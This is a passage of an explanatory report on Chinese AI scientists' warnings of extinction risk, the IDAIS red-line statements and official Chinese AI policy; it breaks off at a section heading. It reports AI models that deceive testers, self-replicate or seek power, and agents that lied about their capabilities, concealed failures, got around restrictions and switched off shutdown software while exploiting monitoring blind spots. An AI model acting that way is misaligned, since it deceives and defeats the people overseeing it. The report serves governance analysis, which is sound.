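# Chinese Scientists' Warnings of Extinction from AI and What Official Chinese Strategy Says

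## The people, the documents and the words at issue

Several of China's best-known AI researchers and policy scholars think artificial intelligence could cause human extinction, and they have signed public statements about the risk. The Chinese state has made AI a national priority in plans, laws and regulations that rarely mention this danger.

In May 2023 a group of Chinese scientists joined Western colleagues in signing the *Statement on AI Risk*, published by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. The statement is a single sentence that begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and lists that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In July 2024 the leadership of the Chinese Communist Party approved a blueprint for economic and social policy, which it issues about once every five years. One clause calls on the state to "institute oversight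 systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing*, quoted the official English version and pointed out that the clause does not specify which threats it means or what form the oversight should take.

How wide is the gap between the scientists' warnings and official strategy, what explains it, and is it narrowing? The answers depend a good deal on who is speaking, the kind of document, and the meaning of a few Chinese words.

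### Four scientists

Andrew Yao (Yao Qizhi) is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. He spent thirty years at American universities before becoming a dean at Tsinghua University in Beijing in 2004. Graduates of his very selective programme there, the Yao Class, have founded leading AI start-ups. Xi Jinping, China's president and the Party's general secretary, has praised Yao's scientific work in a public letter, and Sheehan calls him "perhaps the most respected computer scientist in China".

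Zhang Ya-Qin is dean of the Institute for AI Industry Research at Tsinghua, a state university. He went there after long experience in private industry, including as president of the search-engine company Baidu. He was also a senior adviser to the international scientific report on AI safety that the British government commissioned.

Xue Lan is a public policy scholar, not a computer scientist, and has the closest government ties of the four. He heads Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance and is an outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet. He also chaired the Ministry of Science and Technology's expert committee that published ethical norms for AI in 2021.

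Zeng Yi is a professor at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state research body. He sits on the national committee for AI governance and directs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. He has also served on a United Nations advisory body on AI. When he briefed the Security Council, he spoke of possible human extinction from AI.

Zhang and Zeng signed the 2023 sentence. English lists often put their given names first, as Ya-Qin Zhang and Yi Zeng. That October, Yao, Xue and their co-authors warned in a paper of "the marginalization or extinction of humanity".

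None of the four is a dissident. In China, professors fill government advisory bodies and carry policy ideas to officials, a role that company executives more often play in the United States. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) add in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* that Chinese university presidents are generally Party officials, so research priorities stay in line with national ones. Yao, Xue and Zeng also helped build the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network that represents the country abroad as its counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. Their position gives them access to officials but also reasons to choose their words carefully, which makes the bluntness of some of their statements more striking.

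### Which texts carry weight

Chinese statements about AI may come from Xi, a ministry, a standards committee or a newspaper columnist, but foreign reports tend to attribute them all to "China". The table lists the main kinds of text, very roughly from most to least authoritative.

| Kind of text | Who issues it | Example on AI | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party congress reports and Central Committee decisions | The Party leadership as a body | The July 2024 clause on AI safety | Set priorities for the whole state, without being law |
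| Speeches and initiatives of the top leader | Xi Jinping | A 2018 call for "safe, reliable and controllable" AI | Set the direction; officials do not openly contradict them |
| National plans | State Council | The 2017 plan for world leadership in AI by 2030 | Steer ministries and investment |
| Laws | National People's Congress and its Standing Committee | The 2021 Personal Information Protection Law | Binding; only the Constitution ranks higher |
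| Ministry rules | Usually the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) with other bodies | The 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms | Binding, but below laws and State Council regulations |
| Standards and frameworks | TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee | The AI Safety Governance Framework | Mostly voluntary; may foreshadow rules |
| Think-tank reports | Bodies such as CAICT, under the industry ministry | Studies of foreign AI regulation | No force; a source of ideas and wording |
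| State media commentary | *People's Daily*, *Global Times* and others | Editorials on American calls for a slowdown | From near-official to merely commercial |

The table combines two rankings, one legal and one political. Statute sets the legal ranking, and an English text is available in China Daily's *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023). The Constitution outranks laws, laws outrank the State Council's administrative regulations, and those outrank ministry rules. Under Article 91, a ministry may not add to the obligations of citizens or organisations unless a law or a State Council text gives it grounds. The CAC therefore could not order developers to halt a dangerous training run without a basis in a higher text.

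Many official documents fall outside this scheme but still matter. Brookings' *China's central government seeks to rein in regulatory documents* describes a class of government documents that the Legislation Law does not cover, although officials and the public generally treat them as binding. Technical frameworks have less force. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls TC260's framework non-binding but notes that the CAC guided the work and that the framework may preview coming standards and perhaps regulations.

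Party documents create no direct legal duties for companies, but they have political authority and set priorities for the people who write laws and rules. Analysts at CSIS, a Washington think tank, regard the report to the Party congress as arguably the most authoritative text in the system. In *AI Policy in China*, a talk on behalf of the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, Ng ranks the documents of Central Committee plenums, such as the one in July 2024, among the best signs of what the leadership thinks. The July 2024 text is labelled a "decision" (*jueding*), which is the form for making decisions and arrangements on important matters under the official rules in CECC's *Regulations Regarding Official Document Management Work by Party and Government Institutions*.

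A Party text can lead to binding rules quickly. In December 2020 the Central Committee called for measures on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, in the first Party policy document to do so. The CAC and three other bodies issued rules on recommendation algorithms at the end of 2021, and rules on deepfakes followed in November 2022. Sheehan (2023) shows in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* that the CAC had itself worked to bring its favoured issues to the Central Committee, and then wrote the drafts once the Committee approved. Companies also had some influence. Tencent popularised the term "deep synthesis" as a harmless-sounding substitute for "deepfakes", and regulators adopted it.

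A leader's speech is harder to place in this ranking. In May 2012 the Congressional Research Service's *Understanding China's Political System* described individual leaders' statements as less authoritative than documents approved by committee. Xi became general secretary that November and has since concentrated power in his own hands. According to Sheehan, by 2023 no decision on AI would directly contradict Xi's expressed wishes, but Xi did not appear to be managing AI regulation in detail and left the contents to ministries and their advisers. Xi's statements therefore have more authority than their legal form suggests, but they are often less specific than a ministry rule about what officials should do.

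A phrase can also gain weight when more senior officials adopt it. In 2021, Xue's committee published ethical norms that included a call to "ensure that AI is always under human control". The norms were soft law from a single ministry. In October 2023, Xi introduced a Global AI Governance Initiative that used nearly the same words, giving the principle the top leadership's endorsement.

State media need the most caution because they publish quickly and are easy to quote. The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017) ranks statements by ministry spokespeople and editorials in the *People's Daily*, the newspaper of the Central Committee, as highly authoritative, and places articles in the same paper under the pen name Zhong Sheng some way below them. The *Global Times* belongs to the *People's Daily* but is a commercial paper and does not speak for it. Qi's *US AI 'slow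 down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (2026), published in the *Global Times*, quoted Chinese experts who saw both sides of the American debate as trying to contain China. The article is good evidence that editors in China are free to print this argument, but weak evidence of state policy.

### Why official strategy is not one voice

The texts can still disagree after they are ranked. China's ministries compete to have their own policies adopted, and each sees AI through its own work: the CAC through online content, the science ministry through research, and the industry ministry through manufacturing and commerce. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes how policy has also cycled between control and growth since 2017, depending on how strong China believes its technology and economy to be. A quotation from a year when China was worried about growth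 may therefore be a poor guide to policy two years later.

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower AI development and tighter controls on chip exports to China. A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson dismissed it as "fearmongering". But in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, Zhuang and Sheehan (2026) found that in China's wider technology and policy community, scepticism about Amodei's motives and the plan's feasibility was more common than outright rejection. In conversation, some influential members of that community expressed growing concern about the risks of advanced AI and an interest in slowing down as one response.

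### Four terms for the danger

*Existential risk* (*shengcun fengxian*, 生存风险) is a risk of human extinction or of permanent damage to humanity's prospects. An example would be AI systems displacing people and leaving them no way to recover their position.

*Catastrophic risk* is the risk of very large harm that need not end humanity, such as a small group using an AI model to help make a pathogen that kills millions.

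*Loss of control* (*shikong*, 失控) means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. For example, a program might copy itself to outside computers and keep running after its operators order it to shut down.

*Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work, such as a system that does better research than the best scientists in every field. The computer scientist Gao Wen, who has led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, and his colleagues described one possible route to it in a 2021 paper. According to Sheehan's summary, an AI system might improve itself repeatedly until it far surpassed human cognitive abilities.

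Extinction and catastrophe describe how severe a harm is, whereas loss of control is one way harm might come about. A program that escapes control may only damage a company's servers, and one that obeys its user can still help that user commit murder. An official who promises to prevent loss of control is therefore not necessarily talking about extinction, but has not ruled it out either. Much of the disagreement over Chinese texts is about how far a reference to loss of control can be read as a concern about extinction.

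### One word for safety and security

The word *anquan* (安全) is also hard to translate, because it means both "safety" (freedom from accidents) and "security" (protection against attacks or threats to the state). Chinese leaders have said for years that AI must be *anquan*, reliable and controllable. Sheehan judged from the context that the earlier uses concerned national security and China's sovereign control over the technology, so even "controllable" may have had less to do with runaway machines than with dependence on foreigners. To an English-speaking engineer, however, the phrase sounds like a call for systems that do not malfunction or escape.

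The regulations can be misread in the same way. Since the 2021 rules, developers of certain algorithms have had to complete an *anquan* self-assessment. The term can be translated correctly as "safety evaluation", but the main purpose was initially to keep politically sensitive or otherwise harmful content off the internet. Counting these assessments as precautions against catastrophe would make the gap between scientists and officials look much smaller than it is.

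Sometimes the surrounding text makes the meaning clear. The official translators of the July 2024 decision chose "safety", but the clause is in a part of the document about national security, just after a call to strengthen cybersecurity. It also shares a subsection with food and drug safety, biosecurity and disaster relief, while the rules for online content appear elsewhere. Sheehan inferred that the Party had large-scale threats to public safety in mind. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* similarly takes the grouping as a sign that AI safety now counts as a matter of both national security and public safety, but neither interpretation extends to extinction.

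An appeal to *anquan* can even become an argument for speed instead of caution. Chinese policy advisers like to cite an old Party maxim that "failing to develop is the greatest threat to security." If falling behind the United States is itself a failure of *anquan*, then building more powerful AI faster can count as improving it.

### Explanations of the gap

There are three competing explanations for why official Chinese strategy does not mention extinction. The first is that officials fear the same danger as the scientists but describe it in other words, such as loss of control and public safety. The second is that they think the danger is remote and put economic growth and social stability first. The third is that they avoid the subject because of rivalry with the United States, since they see warnings that lead to calls for restraint as a means of holding China back.

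## The extinction and red-line statements that Chinese scientists signed

Since May 2023, Chinese scientists have signed at least eight joint texts about extreme dangers from AI: the one-sentence extinction statement, five statements from a series of meetings with Western colleagues, and two open calls from the autumn of 2025. The signatories, the danger described, and the action requested of governments vary from text to text.

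### The first signatures, in 2023

The *Statement on AI Risk* is the shortest of the eight and states the outcome most directly. It calls only for making the reduction of extinction risk a global priority, so people who want a ban on the most powerful systems can sign it alongside people who only want more money for research. When the Center for AI Safety published it in May 2023, the Chinese signatories were Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng Yi and Zhan Xianyuan, an assistant professor at Tsinghua. Yao and Xue were not among them.

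Zeng also signed a more demanding text, the March 2023 open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that campaigns for international limits on AI. The letter asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months.

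In October 2023, shortly before the British government's AI Safety Summit, scientists from China, North America and Europe met at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, for the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin convened the meeting with Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian winner of the Turing Award, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. The research non-profit FAR.AI, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley and the Ditchley Foundation hosted it. FAR.AI's *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023) says one aim of the meeting was to prevent worst-case outcomes "including, but not limited to, human extinction".

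The signatories warned that AI might pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades. They wanted mandatory registration and independent audits of advanced systems, procedures for immediately shutting down dangerous systems, and about a third of AI research budgets to go to safety. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) presented these ideas as a call for research and policies to prevent "unacceptable risks from advanced AI".

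IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists four signatories who held posts in mainland China: Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng, and Zhang HongJiang, founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a research institute. Xue is not listed, but this is weak evidence that he disagreed, because his paper with Yao warning of extinction came out in the same month.

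### The five red lines of Beijing

BAAI and the Safe AI Forum, which runs the series, hosted the second dialogue in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. Just over half of the statement's signatories were based in China, and this time Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue and Zeng all signed. So did Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and people from industry, including Zhang Peng, chief executive of the AI developer Zhipu (now Z.ai), and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

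IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) warned of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes" from misuse and loss of control. The signatories expected both dangers to grow as AI approaches or passes human intelligence. They cited the scientists and governments who helped to avert nuclear war during the Cold War as a precedent for cooperation. They then proposed a "non-exhaustive" list of five red lines, with more to come at later meetings. The statement gives each red line in a sentence or two, so this report adds the examples below to illustrate the wording.

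*Autonomous replication or improvement.* No AI system should have the ability to replicate or upgrade itself unless people explicitly approve and help. The same applies to building new AI systems at least as capable as itself. An AI agent would cross this line if, without approval, it copied its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to a rented server or trained a stronger successor. Engineers can use a model to help build the next one without crossing the line, as long as they approve the work and take part in it. It is less clear whether a project crosses the line if a manager approves the goal and machines do everything else, because the statement doesn't specify how much human assistance is required.

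*Power seeking.* An AI system must not act to "unduly increase its power and influence". An agent might cross this line by giving itself administrator rights that its task does not require, or by opening accounts and collecting money that its operators never assigned to it. Whether an action crosses the line depends largely on the word "unduly", because an assistant that asks to see its user's calendar also gains a little power, but legitimately. The signatories offered no way to measure the difference, and this is the vaguest of the five lines.

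The red line on *assisting weapon development* forbids systems that "substantially increase" anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or that breach the conventions on biological and chemical weapons. A system that obeys its user perfectly can still cross this line if the user is malicious. A test would have to measure what specialists call "uplift", which is how much more people can do with the model than with textbooks and a search engine. The signatories did not say how much uplift is "substantial".

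*Cyberattacks.* The signatories wanted to rule out systems that can carry out cyberattacks on their own and cause "serious financial losses or equivalent harm". This line doesn't cover a model that writes malicious code for a criminal to run, but it does cover one that can find a weakness in a hospital's network, break in and disable its computers without further human help.

*Deception.* This line rules out any system that can "consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" how likely or how able it is to cross one of the other four lines. A model that repeatedly hid its knowledge of pathogens during safety tests would clearly breach it. The line is narrower than its title suggests, because it does not forbid every falsehood. A chatbot that invents the title of a book does not breach it. The other lines depend on this one, since regulators can enforce them only if tests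 show what a system can really do. It is also the hardest to enforce, because a system that successfully deceives its testers will look just like a safe one.

Four of the five lines concern what a system can do or enable, and only the line on power seeking concerns what it actually does. A regulator who followed the text literally would therefore have to act on test results, before any harm occurred. A model that copied itself without permission inside a sealed laboratory would arguably have crossed a red line.

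### How the signatories wanted to enforce them

As a first step, the signatories wanted governments to immediately start registering AI models and training runs above a set level of computing power or capability. Each government would then know which advanced systems existed inside its borders and be able to stop a dangerous one from spreading or operating.

National regulators would then adopt matching requirements. International auditors would check each country's rules, and a country that fell short would lose access to global markets. The signatories expected this to prevent both the development and use of systems that breach the lines. The threat of losing access would probably have the least effect on countries with very large home markets, such as the United States and China. The signatories also called for multilateral agreements, with their own enforcement mechanisms, to govern artificial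 general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches human ability across most tasks).

Developers would have to show, through rigorous testing, quantitative guarantees or even mathematical proof, that their systems will not cross the red lines. The scientists recommended red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, and automated tests that could keep up with new models. As at Ditchley, they asked developers and government funders to devote at least a third of their AI research and development budgets to safety.

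The signatories set no figure for the plan's registration thresholds, chose no auditor and proposed no penalty for a company that crossed a line. On the second day they took the proposal to senior Chinese officials and company heads. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the organisers' own account, reports that officials "expressed enthusiasm" but does not name the officials or any commitment they made.

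### Venice and the problem of cheating

The third dialogue was about making the red lines enforceable. The Safe AI Forum and the Berggruen Institute, a think tank, hosted it in Venice from 5 to 8 September 2024. *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, an article by Gardels in the institute's magazine, compares the meeting with Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell's efforts in 1955 to unite scientists from East and West against nuclear weapons.

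IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) warned that losing control of advanced AI or using it maliciously "could lead to catastrophic outcomes for all of humanity", and that nobody had yet developed the science needed to control it. A "global public good" benefits every country, whichever one pays for it. The statement therefore asked states to cooperate on AI safety, separately from their competition over AI's capabilities, and made three proposals.

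Under *emergency preparedness*, each state would set up an authority to detect and respond to AI incidents, and these authorities would then meet in an international body. The body would ensure that every member adopted a minimum set of measures, including model registration, incident reporting, contingency plans and "tripwires", which are warning signs that trigger a response agreed in advance. If a company discovered that its new model could copy itself to outside computers, for example, it would report this to its national authority, which would warn its counterparts abroad, and all of them would follow a plan they had already written. The signatories wanted these arrangements in place regardless of when advanced AI arrives, because they thought that catastrophic risks "could arrive at any time".

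The second proposal, a *safety assurance framework*, would set requirements for developers before an emergency occurs. Regulators would set early-warning thresholds, levels of capability at which a model may be close to a red line. Models below the thresholds would need only limited testing. For a model above them, the developer would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative argument strong enough to convince the scientific community that the design is safe, as engineers in other safety-critical fields already do. Independent auditors would have access to the company's staff, systems and records, and states could require outside experts to approve the safety case before the company trained the model any further. After release, automatic checks would shut the model down if it operated outside the conditions assumed in the safety case.

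The third proposal, for *independent research on safety and verification*, addresses mistrust between countries. A government that restrains its own companies needs to know whether its rivals are doing the same, but neither side wants to reveal its secrets. The signatories asked governments and philanthropists to pay for ways to check a developer's claims without exposing confidential information. Audits, software records and mechanisms built into AI chips might eventually let one state confirm another's declarations about its large training runs. This funding would grow to "a significant fraction" of the world's spending on AI research and development.

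The Venice signatories' more drastic long-term aim was an international regime to prevent the development of models that could pose global catastrophic risks.

Yao, Xue, Zeng and Fu all signed, as did Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief scientist. Sources conflict on whether Zhang Ya-Qin, one of the conveners, signed. His name is missing from the Venice list that IDAIS published with the statement, but *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, a page on FAR.AI's website, marks him as a signatory. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), the organisers' announcement, quotes him praising the dialogues and their statements. It is more likely that he was left off the list than that he refused to sign.

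### Shanghai and deceptive machines

The earlier statements were mostly about systems that did not exist yet. At the fourth dialogue, held in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025, the scientists wrote that some AI systems already showed the "capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". They supported the claim with examples and case studies.

The Shanghai statement therefore took up the danger behind Beijing's fifth red line. If a model can recognise a test and behave well only during the test, registration and safety cases provide much less protection than they appear to. The statement's Chinese title refers to the "alignment and human control" of advanced AI, where alignment means that a system pursues the goals its makers intend. According to IDAIS, the discussions also covered the possibility of AI systems escaping human control.

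The signatories asked for compulsory safety evaluations and red teaming, with monitoring before and after release. They also wanted "global verifiable red lines", with an international body to coordinate standards and verification. This request combined the Beijing and Venice proposals, since rivals gain little from a red line if neither can tell whether the other has crossed it. Finally, the signatories asked for systems that are "safe by design", with safety built in from the start rather than added to a finished product.

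The Safe AI Forum hosted the meeting with the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, where Yao is dean, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue and Fu signed. Wei Kai and Hu Naying of CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, also signed, so the statement had some support close to government. Neither Zeng nor Zhou Bowen, the Shanghai AI Laboratory's director, is listed as a signatory, although Zhou attended and two of the laboratory's researchers signed.

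### Two public calls in the autumn of 2025

Campaigners launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines in September 2025, during the United Nations General Assembly. They wanted governments to reach a political agreement on international red lines, with strong enforcement, by the end of 2026. The French version, *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l’IA*, describes dangers that include engineered pandemics, mass unemployment and systematic human rights violations. It also warns that meaningful human control over AI will become harder to maintain, but it does not mention extinction.

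Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue and Zeng all signed this call. Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Individual Signatories* lists other Chinese signatories, including Tang Jie; Huang Tiejun, who chairs BAAI; Liang Zheng, vice dean of the Tsinghua institute that Xue heads; and Zhan Xianyuan, one of the first Chinese signatories of the extinction statement. BAAI, Zeng's Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and Z.ai signed as organisations.

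Signing the call did not commit the Chinese signatories to any particular red line, because the campaign offered only examples and left the definitions to later talks between scientists and diplomats. The call therefore commits them to less than the Beijing statement does, which specifies its red lines. One of the campaign's examples would prohibit using AI for mass surveillance and social scoring, which would be awkward for a Chinese institution to demand of its own government. The campaign warned that its explanations might not reflect every signatory's views, so the call is weak evidence that the Chinese signatories support that prohibition.

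The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, released the much more specific *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025. The statement asks for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that development would be safe and controllable. An introductory note lists the concerns behind the proposal, from economic obsolescence and loss of freedom to "even potential human extinction".

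This statement calls for the most restraint of the eight texts. Its signatories wanted to stop the development of superintelligence altogether, at least for a time, whereas the Beijing red lines forbid particular abilities and acts and would allow a very intelligent system that stayed within them. The Future of Life Institute named Yao among the scientists who signed, and The Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* reported that both Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin signed. There is no comparable confirmation for Xue and Zeng. They signed the red-lines call a month earlier, but that doesn't show they signed this statement, because a person can favour international limits without supporting a ban on superintelligence.

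### London and the threat of misuse

The Safe AI Forum and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative hosted the fifth dialogue at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026. The dialogue focused on people who use AI to attack others. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) includes the full statement in both languages. The statement describes the spread of AI tools for cyberattacks and biological misuse as a "common threat" to all states.

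The signatories argued that AI helps attackers by enabling more people to cause harm and each of them to cause more of it. They expected groups or individuals with few resources to gain some of the cyberattack capabilities of states within a year. Some AI systems could already carry out operations that used to take specialists weeks, and could find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and browser. The signatories thought some damage was now likely, but that urgent action could still keep it from affecting whole societies.

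The signatories expected biological misuse to follow more slowly. AI systems had begun to outperform experts with doctorates on tasks relevant to pathogen design, and controlled studies had found that the systems gave substantial help in planning virology work. The signatories warned that AI might soon help people design pathogens more dangerous than any in nature.

On cyberattacks, they asked governments and developers to agree on capability levels that would trigger testing before release and, where necessary, a delay. They wanted a legal compact because they did not think voluntary promises were enough. Delay matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because developers cannot recall them after release. For models with the most advanced attack capabilities, developers would check users' identities and give trusted defenders early access to fix weaknesses first.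 Governments would protect hospitals, power grids and other critical systems.

The signatories proposed similar measures for biological risks. Until better defences exist, only approved users, such as researchers at vetted institutions, would have access to the riskiest capabilities and data. Developers would study how to remove dangerous biological knowledge from the data used to train open-weight models, and countries would coordinate on compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders. The signatories also wanted graded oversight, modelled on laboratory biosafety levels, so that developers would not make the most serious judgements alone.

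They compared the possible consequences with the Chernobyl nuclear accident, which harmed the reputation of nuclear power far beyond the plant. An AI catastrophe could similarly deprive society of many of the technology's benefits. A government committed to growth can accept this argument without believing in extinction. The stakes in the English text are "trillions of dollars and millions of lives", while those in the official Chinese translation are hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. Nothing else in the statement suggests that this difference was deliberate.

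Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) confirms that Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin signed. It is unclear whether Xue or Zeng also signed.

### The record of signatures

The table gives the main danger and demand in each text. The last column lists Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue and Zeng wherever they signed, but only some of the other Chinese signatories.

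| Statement | Danger named | Main demand | Chinese signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Statement on AI Risk*, May 2023 | Extinction | Make reducing the risk a global priority | Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng; also Zhan Xianyuan |
| IDAIS, Ditchley, October 2023 | Existential risk in the coming decades | Registration, audits, shutdown procedures | Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng; also Zhang HongJiang |
| IDAIS, Beijing, March 2024 | Catastrophic or even existential risks | Five red lines with international enforcement | Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue, Zeng; also Fu Ying, Zhang Peng, Li Hang |
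| IDAIS, Venice, September 2024 | Catastrophic outcomes for all humanity | Emergency plans, safety cases, verification research | Yao, Xue, Zeng and, on one of two lists, Zhang Ya-Qin; also Fu Ying, Tang Jie |
| IDAIS, Shanghai, July 2025 | AI that deceives its makers and could escape control | Compulsory evaluations, verifiable red lines, safety by design | Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue; also Fu Ying, Wei Kai, Hu Naying |
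| Global Call for AI Red Lines, September 2025 | Pandemics, mass unemployment, weakening human control | International agreement on red lines by the end of 2026 | Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue, Zeng; also Tang Jie, Huang Tiejun |
| *Statement on Superintelligence*, October 2025 | Harms from disempowerment to possible extinction | Prohibit superintelligence until it is safe and has public support | Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin; Xue and Zeng unconfirmed |
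| IDAIS, London, April 2026 | AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse | Testing, delayed release, access controls, stronger defences | Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin; Xue and Zeng unconfirmed |

Zhang Ya-Qin signed all eight texts, if the FAR.AI page is right about Venice. Yao signed all but the first. Zeng has five confirmed signatures. Xue has four, all on texts that propose rules or institutions.

### From "existential risk" to a "common threat"

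The language of the statements became less extreme over three years, though not steadily. The first mentions extinction, and in Beijing the signatories still warned of "existential" risks. In Venice they used "catastrophic" throughout. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是“全球公共产品”,全球合作刻不容缓* (2024), a Chinese account of that meeting, also refers to "catastrophic consequences" (*zainanxing houguo*, 灾难性后果) from misuse or loss of control, so the softer word was not introduced in translation. By London, human attackers had become the main concern, and loss of control appears only near the end of that statement, as one of the wider risks ahead.

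Other evidence suggests that the scientists were still worried about extinction. The Venice signatories wanted developers to prove that their systems would not cross red lines such as those from Beijing, so they had not abandoned the earlier statement. A year after Venice, Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin signed the call to prohibit superintelligence, which refers to extinction. On 30 April 2026, less than two weeks after the London meeting, Xue spoke in Washington at "Existential Risks of Artificial Intelligence and International Cooperation", a public event convened by Senator Bernie Sanders. Xue's institute, Tsinghua I-AIIG, also used the word "existential" in the headline of its report, *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026).

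A change of subject explains much of the shift. The London participants met to discuss attacks, and by then they could point to systems that already made such attacks easier. A joint statement also contains only what all its signatories accept, and the signatories changed. They may also have chosen their words tactically, since governments have agencies that deal with hackers and epidemics but none that deals with extinction. The published texts don't show how much each reason mattered.

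The demands also changed. In Beijing, the signatories wanted to prevent anyone from developing a system that could carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks by itself. Two years later, in London, they described systems close to that line and asked for testing, restricted access and better defences. A government could adopt every measure in the London statement and still let its companies build AI that improves itself without human approval, which the first Beijing red line forbids.

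## What the signatories argue in their own names, and who in China disagrees

A signature shows that a scientist accepts a conclusion, but not why. Yao has warned about systems whose behaviour nobody can guarantee, Zeng about how a superintelligence would treat people, and Xue about the weakness of the agreements meant to govern AI. Many others in Chinese AI find talk of extinction premature, and some suspect it mainly serves American companies.

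### Yao on deception

In June 2025, Yao warned that large models will start to deceive people when they are intelligent enough. He also urged his audience to take "existential risks" seriously. MIRI takes the remarks from a newspaper report of 24 June, and Yao probably made them the day before, at a Tsinghua forum on AI ethics. The journalist 李 (2025), who attended, describes scientists debating with philosophers and social theorists.

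AI safety researchers commonly say that a more intelligent model would be more likely to deceive because of how developers train models. Developers reward behaviour that looks good to a person or an automatic checker. A weak model can earn the reward only by doing the task, but a stronger one may, without any malice, learn that it can also earn it by appearing to do the task, and may learn to recognise when someone is checking.

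A month later Yao gave a more technical reason for concern. *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says* (Jin, 2025) reports an interview in which he said that AGI was arriving faster than expected and that AI lacks the theoretical guarantees of traditional algorithms. A computer scientist can prove that a sorting program will put any list in the right order, including lists nobody has tried. No comparable proof exists for what a large language model will do. Such proofs are the normal standard in the theory of computation, the field where Yao made his name.

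The two remarks fit together. Without proofs, developers have to rely on tests, and a model that deceives its testers can pass them.

Some evidence from Chinese models supports Yao's prediction. AsiaOne's *China's AI agents can lie and scheme* (2026) reports that agents running on models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot lied about their capabilities, and that agents running on Chinese models have also got around restrictions and concealed failures. In October 2026 a Chinese AI safety group published tests of DeepSeek's latest model. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that the model could still switch off its own shutdown software, exploit blind spots in monitoring and, on long tasks, follow orders to deceive.

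The October tests don't fully confirm Yao's warning, however. A model that deceives when instructed to is less alarming than one that deceives without being told to. The group also found stronger safety controls than in DeepSeek's earlier versions, so newer models are not always less safe.

### Zeng on superintelligence and ants

Zeng has been the most explicit of the four about extinction. He told the UN Security Council in July 2023 that AI could replace humankind and cause its extinction, and that this risk exists in both the short and the long term. He said there is a long-term risk because "we haven't given superintelligence any practical reasons why they should protect humankind". He thought doing so might take decades.

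In a March 2024 interview that MIRI also quotes, Zeng said that a superintelligence would see humans the way humans see ants. The comparison is meant to show that a superintelligence could be dangerous without being hostile, just as people who build a road over an ant nest rarely hate ants. Zeng also said that "many people believe" superintelligence would compete with humans for resources and endanger their survival, without predicting it himself.

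The analogy has an obvious weakness. Ants did not design people, but engineers choose how to train an AI system and might be able to make it care about human welfare, in which case the comparison would no longer hold. People also go to some trouble to protect much less intelligent animals. Zeng's remark to the Security Council partly answers this objection, because it concerns work that engineers have not yet done.

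By April 2026 he was making the point in a way that is harder to dispute. He said there was neither scientific evidence nor "a practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough" to avoid catastrophic risk to humans. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to build superintelligence, much as the call to prohibit it does. The argument doesn't depend on a prediction of what a superintelligence would do, and a critic who rejects the comparison with ants may still have no safety method to offer.

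### Zhang's record and Xue's subject

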